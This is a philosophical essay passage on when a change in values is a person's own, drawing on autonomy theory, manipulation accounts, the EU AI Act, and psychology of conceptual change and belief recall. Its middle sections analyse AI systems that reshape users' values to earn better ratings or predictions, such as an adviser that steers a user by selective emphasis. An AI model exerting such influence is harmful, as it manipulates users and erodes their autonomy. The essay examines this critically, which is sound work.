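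Frankfurt's supporters can also ask whether a history is needed at all. Mele imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists keep unconscious for years and then give the complete psychology of an actual person, including apparent memories. A minuteling then lives for a minute at most. If it makes a hard moral decision in that minute, just as the original person would, the decision may be its own even though it has never done anything before.

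Mele takes no side on minutelings. He concludes that it is safer to require that people lack a certain kind of history than to require that they have one. On his proposal, someone isn't responsible for an action if, roughly, the following are all true:

1. For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. They were responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which they didn't consent, suddenly and radically changed the values.
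4. Nothing left of the old values could have led them to act otherwise.

This condition covers the kind woman who becomes a killer, but not someone who has lived with implanted values for ten years. It also depends heavily on the earlier self, as Mele's example of Phil suggests. Phil is a generous man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him that credit because of the surgery. So part of what troubles us about Beth may be that the dean overrode what she cared about, which is also the concern of people who think the earlier self should decide.

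### Learning where a value came from

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, keeps Frankfurt's idea that people are the judges of their own values, but wants them to consider how they came to hold those values. He counts a value as someone's own if they wouldn't feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how it arose. Being alienated from a value means experiencing it as an outside force, wanting to be rid of it and resisting its effects, which is more than doubting it.

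Christman describes a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activity only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. Someone else may think their parents were too strict and still accept the character that resulted. They pass Christman's test, because it concerns their attitude to the trait in light of its history, not their attitude to the history itself.

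Because the test relies on later approval, it has to deal with influences that produce their own approval. Christman excludes reflection under conditions that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that leaves little room for questions. Elsa's gratitude therefore doesn't count as long as the cult drugs and pressures her. Beth's case is harder because, if the dean confessed, she might be furious with him and still love philosophy, much as people accept their own characters despite a strict upbringing. Ann's values make her approval of them as certain as the implant makes Beth's, so it is hard to argue that the implant distorts Beth's reflection by guaranteeing her approval.

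Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an earlier version of Christman's test that gives a clearer answer about Beth. It requires that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Beth would presumably have resisted if she had known what was happening. But people also resist changes they come to regard as entirely their own, as when a man struggles for months against falling in love.

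Christman himself describes a case where reflection misleads. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. When he reflects, his Christian upbringing leads him to describe his love as a friend's concern. Because reflection alienates Jude from his strongest feelings, his scruples would count as his own under a simple version of the test, but his love would not.

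Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that the test is too weak. Only deep alienation fails it, so it excludes little more than people too divided to present a minimally settled self to others. Someone who felt lasting unease after learning how they came to hold a value would still pass. That may be acceptable in a theory of autonomy, which has to cover people with ordinary inner conflicts. But endorsing a value means approving of it on reflection, and not being repelled by it falls well short of that. Christman's test is therefore better at identifying changes that aren't a person's own than at showing that someone endorses a change.

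### Being able to stop

Under Ammann's test, a change such as Daniel's is legitimate to the extent that the person directed it and could slow, stop or redirect it while it was happening. The test depends less on how the person feels afterwards.

In a later essay in the series, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she applies the test to AI systems that predict what people want. Such a system can get better results by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. An assistant that orders someone's meals might do well by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries, even if nobody intended this. The user takes no real part in the change, and the system makes it harder for them to change course by choosing what they see.

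A commenter on the essay distinguishes accidental influence from influence that a system has an incentive to exert. Many recommender systems pick the item a user is most likely to engage with now. They may make tastes more uniform, but only as a side effect. A system trained to get good results over many steps has an incentive to change its users if doing so will improve its results. The commenter adds that even a wholly benevolent company would face this problem, because it would have to specify which changes are legitimate, and nobody knows exactly how to do that.

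Being able to stop a change isn't much protection if the change removes the wish to stop it. Finley could have closed the app on any evening, but each week he had less reason to want to. Ammann's test therefore has to require both the ability to stop and some ability to notice the change and consider whether to continue.

The test also seems to rule out some good changes. A new parent can't pause parenthood to think it over, and stopping a change partway may be more dangerous than finishing it. Ammann accepts that her test would forbid pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She thinks dropping this requirement would risk much worse outcomes.

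According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to be able to give up their deepest commitments, since some commitments define people completely. For example, a mother who couldn't stop loving her son if she tried isn't a victim of manipulation. This is compatible with requiring that people be able to change course while a value is forming, as long as they don't have to be able to afterward.

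### One conversation with an AI adviser

All of these tests treat manipulation as a bad way for a change to come about, so it matters what counts as manipulation. Suppose Maya spends every weekend with her widowed father because she thinks a daughter owes her father that. She is exhausted and asks an AI adviser what to do. It asks how tired she is, tells her truthfully that many families pay for care, and suggests that feeling guilty doesn't prove she has a duty. It never asks what her father wants. After an hour she no longer believes she owes him her weekends, and she is relieved. Its developer trained the adviser on users' ratings, and relieved users give high ratings.

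One influential account defines manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Maya reads every word and knows she is getting advice, but she doesn't know about the ratings. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that the account has to specify what must be hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If hiding the way the message was produced is enough, the adviser manipulated Maya. But then a notice about the ratings would have prevented the manipulation, even if the conversation had gone the same way. Klenk worries that this makes it the victim's job to see through the influence. The account also leaves out open manipulation such as nagging.

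Other accounts define manipulation as *bypassing reason*. If this means influencing someone the way a subliminal message does, the adviser doesn't manipulate Maya, because she thinks throughout the conversation. If it includes any influence through feelings, the questions about her tiredness are manipulative, but so is a friend's request that she imagine being in her father's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a subtler version by Massimo Renzo, on which manipulators exploit people's ability to reason to make them respond worse to their reasons. This is closer to what happened, since Maya reasons well from a one-sided set of considerations. But Renzo requires the manipulator to do this intentionally, and the adviser may have no intentions.

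According to Robert Noggle's early account, manipulators try to induce faulty attitudes, which include false beliefs, inappropriate emotions and too much attention to things that matter less. The adviser drew Maya's attention to her tiredness and away from her father, and relieved her guilt. Whether her new attitudes are faulty depends on what she owes him. People who think she owes him her weekends will say the adviser led her into a mistake, while others will say it corrected one. So if the standard is objective, we have to settle the moral question before we can judge the process. Some philosophers instead use the influencer's standard, and count influence as manipulation only if the influencer regards the resulting attitudes as faulty. But the adviser may have no view about what daughters owe their fathers.

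Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is *careless influence*, which he now calls indifferent influence. Such influence is meant to have some effect, but its method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. The adviser's replies took the form they did because similar replies had earned high ratings. On this view, they were manipulative even if every sentence was true, and even if Maya owed her father less than she thought. To detect such manipulation, Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if the aim had been to reveal the relevant reasons. With that aim, the adviser would surely have asked about her father.

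Careless influence fits this conversation best, because we can use it to identify a fault without first deciding what daughters owe their fathers. But it is hard to apply. Maya can't see how the company trained the adviser, and Klenk notes that users have a questionable record of spotting manipulation. He also concedes that all generative AI might count as manipulative under this definition, which would then be useless for telling good systems from bad ones. And a system whose developers had carefully trained it to lay out reasons might still leave out her father, in which case it wouldn't be manipulative but Maya would be no better informed.

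Even if the adviser manipulated her, Maya might go on to endorse her new view. Suppose she talks to her father the next day and learns that he would like her company, but not every weekend. She thinks about it for a month and still believes that she used to overestimate her duty. Her view now rests on her father's answer and her own reflection as well as the adviser's replies. If the way a change came about decides whether it is someone's own, then what the person did after the initial influence has to count too.

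### Childhood, love and force

Small children can't consent to their first values or direct how they form. If a value were someone's own only when they had done these things, nobody's first values would be their own, and later values grow out of those. Frankfurt's supporters don't have this problem, since they don't ask where values came from. The philosopher Michael McKenna, whom Mele quotes, thinks that for children just starting to be responsible, it is "just dumb luck what values they start with". He suggests that the content of the values matters instead, because some are bad enough to impair a child's moral agency.

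Mele replies with the example of a kind little boy called Mickey, who is almost old enough to have some responsibility for what he does. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him, although he wasn't responsible for his old values either. Part of Mele's explanation is that Mickey had already changed some of his behaviour by learning from its results, so he had a little control over what he valued.

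If control comes in degrees, we can judge an upbringing by whether it lets the child's control grow. Parents may teach a daughter their religion without asking her, provided they leave her able to question it later. A school that punishes every question is worse by this standard, even if it teaches the same beliefs.

Teachers and lovers change people who are old enough to object, often without giving them reasons. Suppose Omar falls in love with Ruth, who volunteers at a hospice, and starts volunteering there to be near her. A year later he cares deeply about the patients. He didn't set out to acquire this value, and no argument persuaded him. But he knows how it began and isn't troubled by that, so he passes Christman's test.

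Now suppose Omar discovers that Ruth manipulated him, and only pretended to like him because the hospice needed volunteers. He may never speak to her again, but he might still keep sitting with the patients, and it would be odd to tell him that he doesn't really care about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a similar case, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that gives her new career options and makes her better at examining herself. The student may end up more autonomous than she would otherwise have been.

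A forced change can also be good. Mele reverses Mickey's story with Mike, a rascal who receives kind values overnight and is nice to a playmate the next day. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit for this. In an adult version, a court could make a violent man choose between a course and prison, or it could order an operation that makes him gentle. Whether he takes the course or has the operation, he ends up gentle and is glad of it. If he takes the course, the court forces him only to attend. He could sit through it without engaging, but over several months he begins to understand how frightened his partner has been. The operation makes him gentle without giving him anything to understand or any chance to resist the change.

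The first change can be the man's own despite the threat of prison, while the second isn't, at least on the morning after the operation. People who think so can still believe that the court should order the operation if nothing else would protect his partner. They can justify it without pretending that he endorsed the change.

Ten years later, the answer about the operation may be different. By then, the man has had many chances to lose his temper, has argued with people who think gentleness is weakness, and has had time to wonder whether he agrees with them. Frankfurt's view becomes more plausible over time because the man's approval now also reflects what he has experienced and thought since the operation. Time alone can't be enough, though, since Elsa might also spend ten years in her cult. The deciding factor seems to be whether the person could question the value during those years and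 give it up if they stopped believing in it.

### What existing rules adopt

Lawmakers and AI developers have to act before philosophers agree on an account of manipulation. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Franklin and colleagues, prohibited AI systems that used subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that caused physical or psychological harm. This rule was a narrow version of the hidden-influence account, with harm as an extra condition.

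Article 5 of the Act as adopted in 2024 is broader. It also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the technique's objective or only its effect. The prohibition applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, because the Act's preamble counts techniques that people notice but can't resist as manipulative. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

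Article 5 would probably not prohibit Maya's adviser. Harm to other people counts, and her father might be lonelier, but a few missed weekends are unlikely to be significant harm. The prohibition also concerns decisions and behaviour, so it does not easily cover a slow change in what someone values. Article 5 would probably also allow a chatbot that used hidden techniques to make its users love jazz.

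AI developers' rules for their own models can apply even when no one is harmed. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version, since revised, barred models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its examples of steering included psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. Maya's adviser clearly emphasised some things over others, but it is less clear that a trained tendency to please people is an agenda.

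Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, draws on several accounts. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also uses a test closer to Christman's, under which people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Another warning sign is if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. That check is useful against hidden influence, but Maya's adviser could have comfortably disclosed everything it told her, because it misled her by failing to ask a question about her father.

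## How learners change their concepts and what becomes of the old ones

Jane, the music student, hears more in a slow movement than she used to. Pete thinks he was confused about what his family owed him. Both are comparing an old view with a new one after adopting the new one. Jane couldn't have made the comparison earlier because she didn't know what there was to hear. Can anyone fairly judge between an old view and a new one that their earlier self could not have understood? The later self may still be able to consult the old view if it survives learning, but otherwise has nothing to compare the new one with.

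Researchers have studied changes in concepts most closely in people learning science. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Someone who learns the traits of an unfamiliar animal adds facts to concepts they already have. A child who learns that the Earth is a sphere has to revise the concepts themselves, which psychologists call conceptual change.

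### Four models of conceptual change

In 1982 the education researcher George Posner and three colleagues proposed that learners give up a concept for much the same reasons scientists give up a theory. Learners must be dissatisfied with the old concept and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful (helpful with further problems).

In *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, the psychologist Susan Carey describes students who have had a year of college physics and still draw two forces on a coin rising after a toss: gravity, and a stronger upward force left over from the throw. A physicist draws only gravity. On Posner's model, a student might start to wonder where the leftover force is stored and what uses it up. They would then have to understand how a coin can rise with nothing pushing it, see that this fits other things they accept, such as a puck gliding across ice, and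 find that it helps explain, say, how satellites move.

Someone who changes their mind this way has found a fault in the old view by their own standards, so they would understandably endorse the change. But people often respond to a contradiction in other ways. *Could recent advances and new perspectives in science education and conceptual change…* (2024) summarises a review of 86 articles, which found eleven kinds of response among learners who met information that conflicted with their views. Some learners ignored the information, doubted it or reinterpreted it to fit, and some lost confidence in the old view without arriving at a new one. Only a minority changed their view outright. Learners also seemed to need an alternative view, a conceptual "plan B", before the contradiction could help them. Likewise, an argument against the priest's faith might have little effect until he can imagine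 how he would live without it.

Carey studies how concepts split and merge. Young children say that a small piece of styrofoam weighs nothing. They have a single concept of heaviness where adults have two, weight and density (how heavy something is for its size). If such a child is asked whether steel is denser than wood, the child hears a question about heaviness and may reasonably want to know how big the pieces are. Children also merge concepts, for example when they first think of animals as alive and plants as not, and later see both as living things.

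This is a problem for prospective endorsement. Before Clara learned that people can deceive without saying anything false, she would have taken a question about misleading people as a question about lying. She could have answered sincerely, but no one could have learned from her answer what she thought of the value she was about to acquire.

Michelene Chi, another psychologist, thinks the hardest changes move a concept from one basic kind of thing to another. Many people think of heat as a substance that flows in and out of objects and can be trapped by a thick coat. In physics, heat is a process in which energy passes between things at different temperatures. Learning more about how fast the substance flows won't bring a student any closer to the physics concept, because no such substance exists.

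Stella Vosniadou studied how children respond to lessons that conflict with their basic assumptions. Children assume that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall down. When adults tell them that the Earth is round, some conclude that it is a disc. Others describe a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside. Still others describe two Earths, a flat one we live on and a round one in the sky. Each of these models lets children accept what they are told while keeping their old assumptions.

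Hybrid concepts matter to anyone who relies on stepwise endorsement. A child who believes in two Earths can sincerely approve of every lesson so far without understanding where the lessons are leading. Likewise, a new member of a religious order might endorse "obedience" at each stage while meaning something much milder by it than the order does.

### Terms that do not translate

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn is the best-known source of the worry that people on either side of a major change can't compare their views. He called such views incommensurable, literally "without a common measure". Carey's example is the concept of motion, since no term in Galileo's theory means what Aristotle meant by the word. For Aristotle, motion included growth and decay as well as movement from place to place, and smoke rose because it was heading for its natural place. Galileo studied only movement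 through space, and his theory had no natural places. He also distinguished average speed from speed at an instant, which Aristotle had not done.

The most extreme form of this view holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to every other concept in the theory. Any change of theory would then change all of the concepts, including those needed to describe the evidence, so people couldn't compare the two theories fairly. According to Carey, most philosophers of science have rejected this version. The narrower claim that remains is that some core concepts change so much that people can't translate them, while much else stays the same. Carey also allows that some famous mistakes involve no change of concept. For example, a novice who wrongly believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones may mean exactly what a physicist means by "heavier" and "faster".

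Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, add that two conflicting theories must share some concepts and describe some of the same things, or they wouldn't be theories of the same subject. A child with no concept of density can still see that a big log floats and a small steel bolt sinks. She and an adult can both use that observation, though only the adult can explain it.

Kuhn later stressed that people can learn a vocabulary they can't translate, as historians do when they learn to read Aristotle. An adult can learn what a child means by "heavy" and see why it usually works, but the child can't yet learn what the adult means by "dense". This asymmetry favours the later self, and it fits Taylor's idea that one view may be able to explain the other but not the reverse. It would also apply to a former priest who still knows how to use the word "grace". But someone who can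 use both vocabularies may still represent the old one unfairly.

### Old ideas under time pressure

Carey, Chi and Vosniadou all describe the new concept as growing out of the old one. Shtulman and Lombrozo point out that models like these assume the new concept replaces the old one, but a series of experiments suggests that the old concept remains after the change is complete.

Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements about nature as true or false, as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. Half of the statements have the same answer on a childhood view and a scientific one, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". The rest have different answers, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". If the scientific view had replaced the childhood one, students should have found both kinds about equally easy. Instead, they were right about 84% of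 the time when the views agreed, taking 3.3 seconds on average, and 63% of the time when the views conflicted, taking 3.8 seconds. Some errors may only show that students never learned the science, but the delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers, so it is better evidence that the childhood view persists.

The pair published a larger version in 2012, with 150 students and 50 concepts. They found signs of conflict for 86% of the concepts, as Shtulman and Harrington (2016) report in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*.

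Shtulman and Harrington then tested whether decades of use would remove the conflict. They compared 104 students with 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. Conflicting statements took the students an extra 0.36 seconds and the older adults an extra 0.69 seconds. The older adults were slower at everything, though, and as a share of usual response time the delays were much closer, at roughly 10% and 12%. The conflict was still present in the older group after some forty more years.

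The older group included ten science professors. They made fewer mistakes than the others, but they too slowed down when science and intuition disagreed:

| Older adults | Drop in accuracy on conflicting statements | Extra time on conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |
| Humanities professors | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
| Non-professors | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |

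The differences in extra time were not statistically significant, but with only ten science professors, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of expertise. Most of the statements were also outside each professor's own field. A chemist, for example, has no special reason to think about evolution or fractions.

Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to remove the conflict by giving 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. The matter tutorial explained that lightning isn't matter but vapours are, even though people can't see or feel them. Students' accuracy on counterintuitive statements about the subject they were taught rose from 81% to 92%. They also answered faster afterwards, but they sped up just as much in the subject they weren't taught, so practice was probably responsible. In another experiment, with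 100 students, showing scientific images such as force diagrams between the statements also improved accuracy but not speed. Shtulman and Young conclude that people who learn science acquire an additional way of thinking and have to learn when to give it priority.

Research on Alzheimer's disease points the same way, though less clearly. Shtulman and Harrington describe patients who, like young children, judged the sun and the wind to be alive but flowers and trees not to be. The same patients had no comparable trouble with similarly demanding physical reasoning tasks. One interpretation is that the disease weakened their ability to suppress a childhood view they had never lost. Another is that they may have lost their biological knowledge and formed a simple new theory based on what moves. The contrast with healthy people also isn't sharp. Zaitchik and Solomon, in *Animist thinking in the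 elderly and in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*, found that many healthy elderly people also attributed life to things like the sun and fire, although half of the patients went further and included cars or lamps.

Some researchers doubt that novices have theories and think they instead have a loose collection of beliefs, applying whichever ones a problem brings to mind. If so, the delays come from clashes between individual beliefs, and no whole outlook survives. Shtulman and Harrington reply that people slowed down on at least four of the five concepts in every subject area, which is more than a few stray beliefs would explain. But many people's values are probably less coherent than their beliefs about physics, and someone who never had a coherent outlook can't return to one.

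### What the later self can still consult

If the old view persists, the later self can judge the change better than the replacement models imply. A former priest may still feel drawn to prayer and know what he would once have said about a death in the family. He can consider that response alongside the one he would give now, while his devout earlier self had only the first.

But the experiments measure an impulse that people have to suppress, which is far from giving the old view a fair hearing. A physicist who feels for a fraction of a second that the bigger ball should land first isn't weighing the merits of Aristotle's view. The old view also survives alongside the new one, so its survival wouldn't let the priest's adviser in Sobel's argument recover what it was like never to have doubted. Nor does it guarantee that people remember accurately what they used to believe.

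A more demanding test would be to ask the later self to defend the old view in terms that someone who still holds it would accept. If Parfit's Russian, in middle age, could still argue for giving away his land as well as he did at twenty-five, his wife would have some reason to think he had considered his old ideals and rejected them. If he could only call them childish, she might suspect that he no longer understood them.

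The coexistence of old and new concepts also affects how we should interpret relapses. Endorsement is approval given after reflection, so a response that emerges under time pressure or in illness is weak evidence against it. If the former priest becomes confused in his last illness and starts to pray, this is weak evidence that he had believed all along or that his atheism was never really his. We wouldn't say that a biologist with Alzheimer's disease who calls the sun alive has revealed her true opinion of it. Similarly, occasional boredom at a jazz concert doesn't show that Elsa's love of jazz is the cult's and not hers, since Daniel may feel the same boredom.

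Shtulman and Lombrozo favor the explanation that old theories persist because they stay useful. Asking what a long neck is good for is often enough to explain why giraffes have one, and it is much faster than working through the ancestors, mutations and selection pressures. Shtulman and Harrington also suggest that everyday life keeps reinforcing intuitive theories, since people say "sunrise" and "warm coat", and the sun looks as though it moves.

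An abandoned value may get no such support. A man who leaves a strict church and moves to another city could go for years without hearing anyone speak well of his old ideals. A cult deliberately cuts its members off from anyone who might remind them of what they used to care about. The science experiments therefore can't show that old values last as well as old ideas about physics do. Whether old values last may depend on the company a person keeps, which is another reason to worry about influences that isolate people.

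### Where nobody has the answer key

Amin, Levin and Levrini (2023), in *Theorizing concept learning in physics education research*, describe conceptual change as ending in understanding "consistent with the accepted knowledge" in a domain. Many values have no equivalent body of accepted knowledge. Shtulman and Valcarcel could count "The sun revolves around the Earth" as a mistake because astronomers agree that it is false. If a new vegetarian hesitates before agreeing that eating meat is wrong, the delay might show that two views are in conflict, but it can't show which is the misconception.

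Religious belief is an intermediate case. In three experiments, Barlev asked Christian believers to judge statements about God. People ordinarily have some false beliefs, so "God has beliefs that are false" fits our intuitions about persons but contradicts Christian teaching. Believers were slower and less accurate on statements like this than on those where intuition and teaching agree. So old intuitions can persist alongside a newer view even when that view isn't scientific. But the researcher still scored answers against Christian doctrine, and the experiments give an atheist no reason to accept that doctrine.

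Two theories from education deal with changes outside science. Jack Mezirow based one of them, *transformative learning*, on his study of women returning to college in the 1970s. He thought a change often begins with a "disorienting dilemma", an experience that a person can't make sense of using their existing assumptions. A woman who has always put her husband's career first might meet classmates who never considered doing so. She begins to ask where her assumption came from, discusses it with others, tries out new roles and eventually builds a life around a different view.

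Mezirow didn't think every such change was an improvement. He considered a new perspective better if it was more inclusive, more discriminating, more open to other views and better able to make sense of experience. These criteria allow someone to call a change learning without already knowing the right answer. But they are also values, and some people reject them. A woman who enters a convent might say she needs to give up being open to every other way of life.

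Jan Meyer and Ray Land, who study university teaching, introduced the idea of a *threshold concept* in 2003. Such a concept transforms how a student sees a subject, connects things that seemed unrelated, often troubles the student at first, and is probably irreversible. One of their examples is opportunity cost in economics, the idea that the cost of doing something includes the best alternative a person gives up to do it. Irreversibility is compatible with the coexistence findings, because students who can't easily unlearn the new concept still keep the old way of thinking.

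Suppose an economics student has lunch with her grandmother every Sunday. After learning about opportunity cost, she realises that each lunch takes three hours she could spend on paid work. The concept helps her see what she gives up by going, but not how much lunch with her grandmother matters. She might stop going and say that economics taught her what her time was worth, while another student could learn the same concept and value the lunches more because of what she gives up for them. The same lesson can therefore improve someone's concepts and worsen their values, though an exam would test only the concepts.

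Values can also change without anyone learning a new concept. In a controlled study published in 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charitable giving.

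The researchers also had campus dining receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. So the class seems to have changed what students bought as well as their questionnaire answers.

These students already knew what meat, suffering and cruelty were. Their earlier selves could have understood the conclusion, so incommensurability didn't prevent a fair comparison. It's still unclear whether they learned something. A vegetarian would probably say that the class corrected an oversight, while a rancher might say that it presented one side well. The study also couldn't separate the effects of the article, the video and the discussion. Students may have found the argument convincing, or felt awkward about ordering a burger in front of their classmates.

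Knowing what helps people change their concepts doesn't resolve this either. *A systematic review of factors that predict and mediate conceptual change* (Olaogun and Hunsu, 2025) examined 14 studies. Students were more likely to change their concepts if they wanted to master the material, found it interesting and enjoyed it. Attention and deep engagement with the material helped explain the effect. This matches Callard's contrast between Jane, who wants to understand music, and Brad, who only wants the grade. In a physics course these are signs of good learning, because the textbook is right. But a cult's course could also be absorbing and enjoyable, and Elsa could study hard because she sincerely wanted to understand it.

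## What people later say about views they gave up

When Daniel says he is glad he came to love jazz, he may mean that jazz is worth loving, which he can judge by listening. He may also mean that the change was a good one, which he has to judge by comparing how he is now with his memory of being bored by jazz. If people misremember their old views, they base their approval of the change on a past they have partly made up.

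### Recalling an opinion after changing it

Psychologists have tested this by recording what people think, changing their minds, and asking them what they used to think. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students at the start of a semester to rate from 1 to 9 their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They invited back only students with fairly strong views, 128 for one experiment and 117 for another. After 7 to 11 weeks in the first experiment and 6 to 10 in the second, each student read an article of about 1,900 words that used scientific research to argue for one side. The students then gave their current belief and tried to recall their original answer.

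The table gives the average scores. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for half of the views, so 1 is always the most extreme form of a student's original opinion and 5 means "unsure".

| | Recorded at the start | Belief after reading | Recalled starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, article against their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First experiment, article for their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
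| Second experiment, article against their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second experiment, article for their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an article against their view shifted their opinion by about 1.8 points, but they remembered their original opinion as about 1.35 points closer to the new one than it had been. The second experiment gave nearly the same figures. The students therefore reported only about a quarter of the change in their opinions.

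Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and Wolfe and Williams had picked students with strong answers. Even students whose article supported their view moved slightly towards the middle and misremembered their earlier answers by about 0.4 points. If we subtract both, the article accounts for a change of about 1.4 points and a recall error of about 0.9 points, which is still roughly two thirds of the change.

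Students who remembered the article better were no more accurate about what they themselves used to think. This raises a difficulty for the view that each step must be something learned, because Jane could understand a slow movement perfectly and still be wrong about what she used to hear in it.

Few of the students had children, so they probably didn't care much about spanking, and whether it works is more a question of fact than of value. In an older experiment, from 1973, Goethals and Reckman studied high school students' attitudes to busing, an issue that divided whole cities. Busing meant sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to integrate the schools racially. The students discussed it in small groups where everyone seemed to agree except one person, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued strongly for the other side. The students shifted towards that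 person's position. When they tried to recall their original attitudes, their answers were closer to their new attitudes than to what they had first said.

Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. *Awareness of Belief Change About Gun Control Predicts Information Seeking* (Denison, 2019) replicated the result with articles about gun control. *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs* (Hessler, Simon and colleagues, 2014) used articles about television violence to test whether people were only trying to look consistent. If they were, students who recalled their old belief before stating the new one should have remembered it better, but they didn't. Their average error was about 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 for students who stated the new belief first, and the difference was not statistically significant.

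### Working out the past from the present

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people infer their old attitudes more than they remember them. They start from what they think now and ask whether they are likely to have changed. Most people assume their attitudes are stable, so they conclude that they used to think roughly what they think today.

The theory also predicts the opposite mistake, that people who expect to have changed will exaggerate the difference. In 1984 Ross and Michael Conway studied students who had taken a course in study skills. The students remembered their skills before the course as worse than they had rated them at the time. They could therefore believe that they had improved, although their grades showed no benefit. Students still on the waiting list made no such systematic error.

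This second mistake matters more for conversions, therapy and education, where everyone involved expects a change. A convert who describes years of emptiness before finding God may be remembering accurately, but a convert whose old life was fairly pleasant would also have some reason to remember it as empty, since their new community probably thinks of life without God that way. If Elsa recalls that she was afraid of strong feelings before the cult's course, that memory isn't independent evidence for what the course taught her.

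Loyalty to a group can lead people to overstate or understate their earlier views. *Learning from the past?* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a German study in which people answered questions about the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and tried to recall their answers at the end of 2022. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how much risk they had seen and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people underestimated both. The errors were largest among people who saw their vaccination status as an important part of who they were. In a follow-up study, a substantial payment for correct answers reduced the bias, so the errors weren't simply due to forgetting, and some people could recall their views more accurately when they had a reason to try.

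### Defending an answer one never gave

In these experiments, people had at least changed their minds before they misremembered their earlier views. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have reversed the order by misleading people about their own opinions and then checking whether those opinions change to match. The method relies on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice when someone swaps their choice for another.

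In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) gave 140 people a survey on a tablet. Participants rated their agreement with 12 proposals, such as returning Swedish schools from local to national control, from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. Without the participants' knowledge, the tablet had moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had opposed national control now appeared to favour it. All participants had to read out each answer and say what it meant, and half also had to explain why they held that view. They could correct an answer at any time.

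Participants accepted 52% of the swapped answers as their own, and 50% in a second experiment with 232 people. They were more likely to object when they had been confident of the original answer and had put it near one end of the scale. People who did well on a short test of analytical thinking also caught more swaps, but people who described themselves as more politically engaged did not.

The participants answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later. The table shows how often their new answer fell on the opposite side of the scale from their original one.

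| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted swaps, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Untouched answers, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Accepted swaps, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Untouched answers, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

People who had to give reasons for an answer they had never given moved about 10 points further towards it than people who only read it out. This extra shift showed no clear sign of fading after a week and didn't depend on how long they talked.

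Being able to defend a view is therefore weak evidence about how one came to hold it. Strandberg and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments of this kind, people's explanations of swapped choices did not differ in meaning or emotion from their explanations of real ones. Asking people to give reasons for a view can also strengthen it. If Elsa's sister tries to find out whether Elsa endorses her new values by asking her to explain at length why they matter, Elsa may finish the conversation more attached to them than before.

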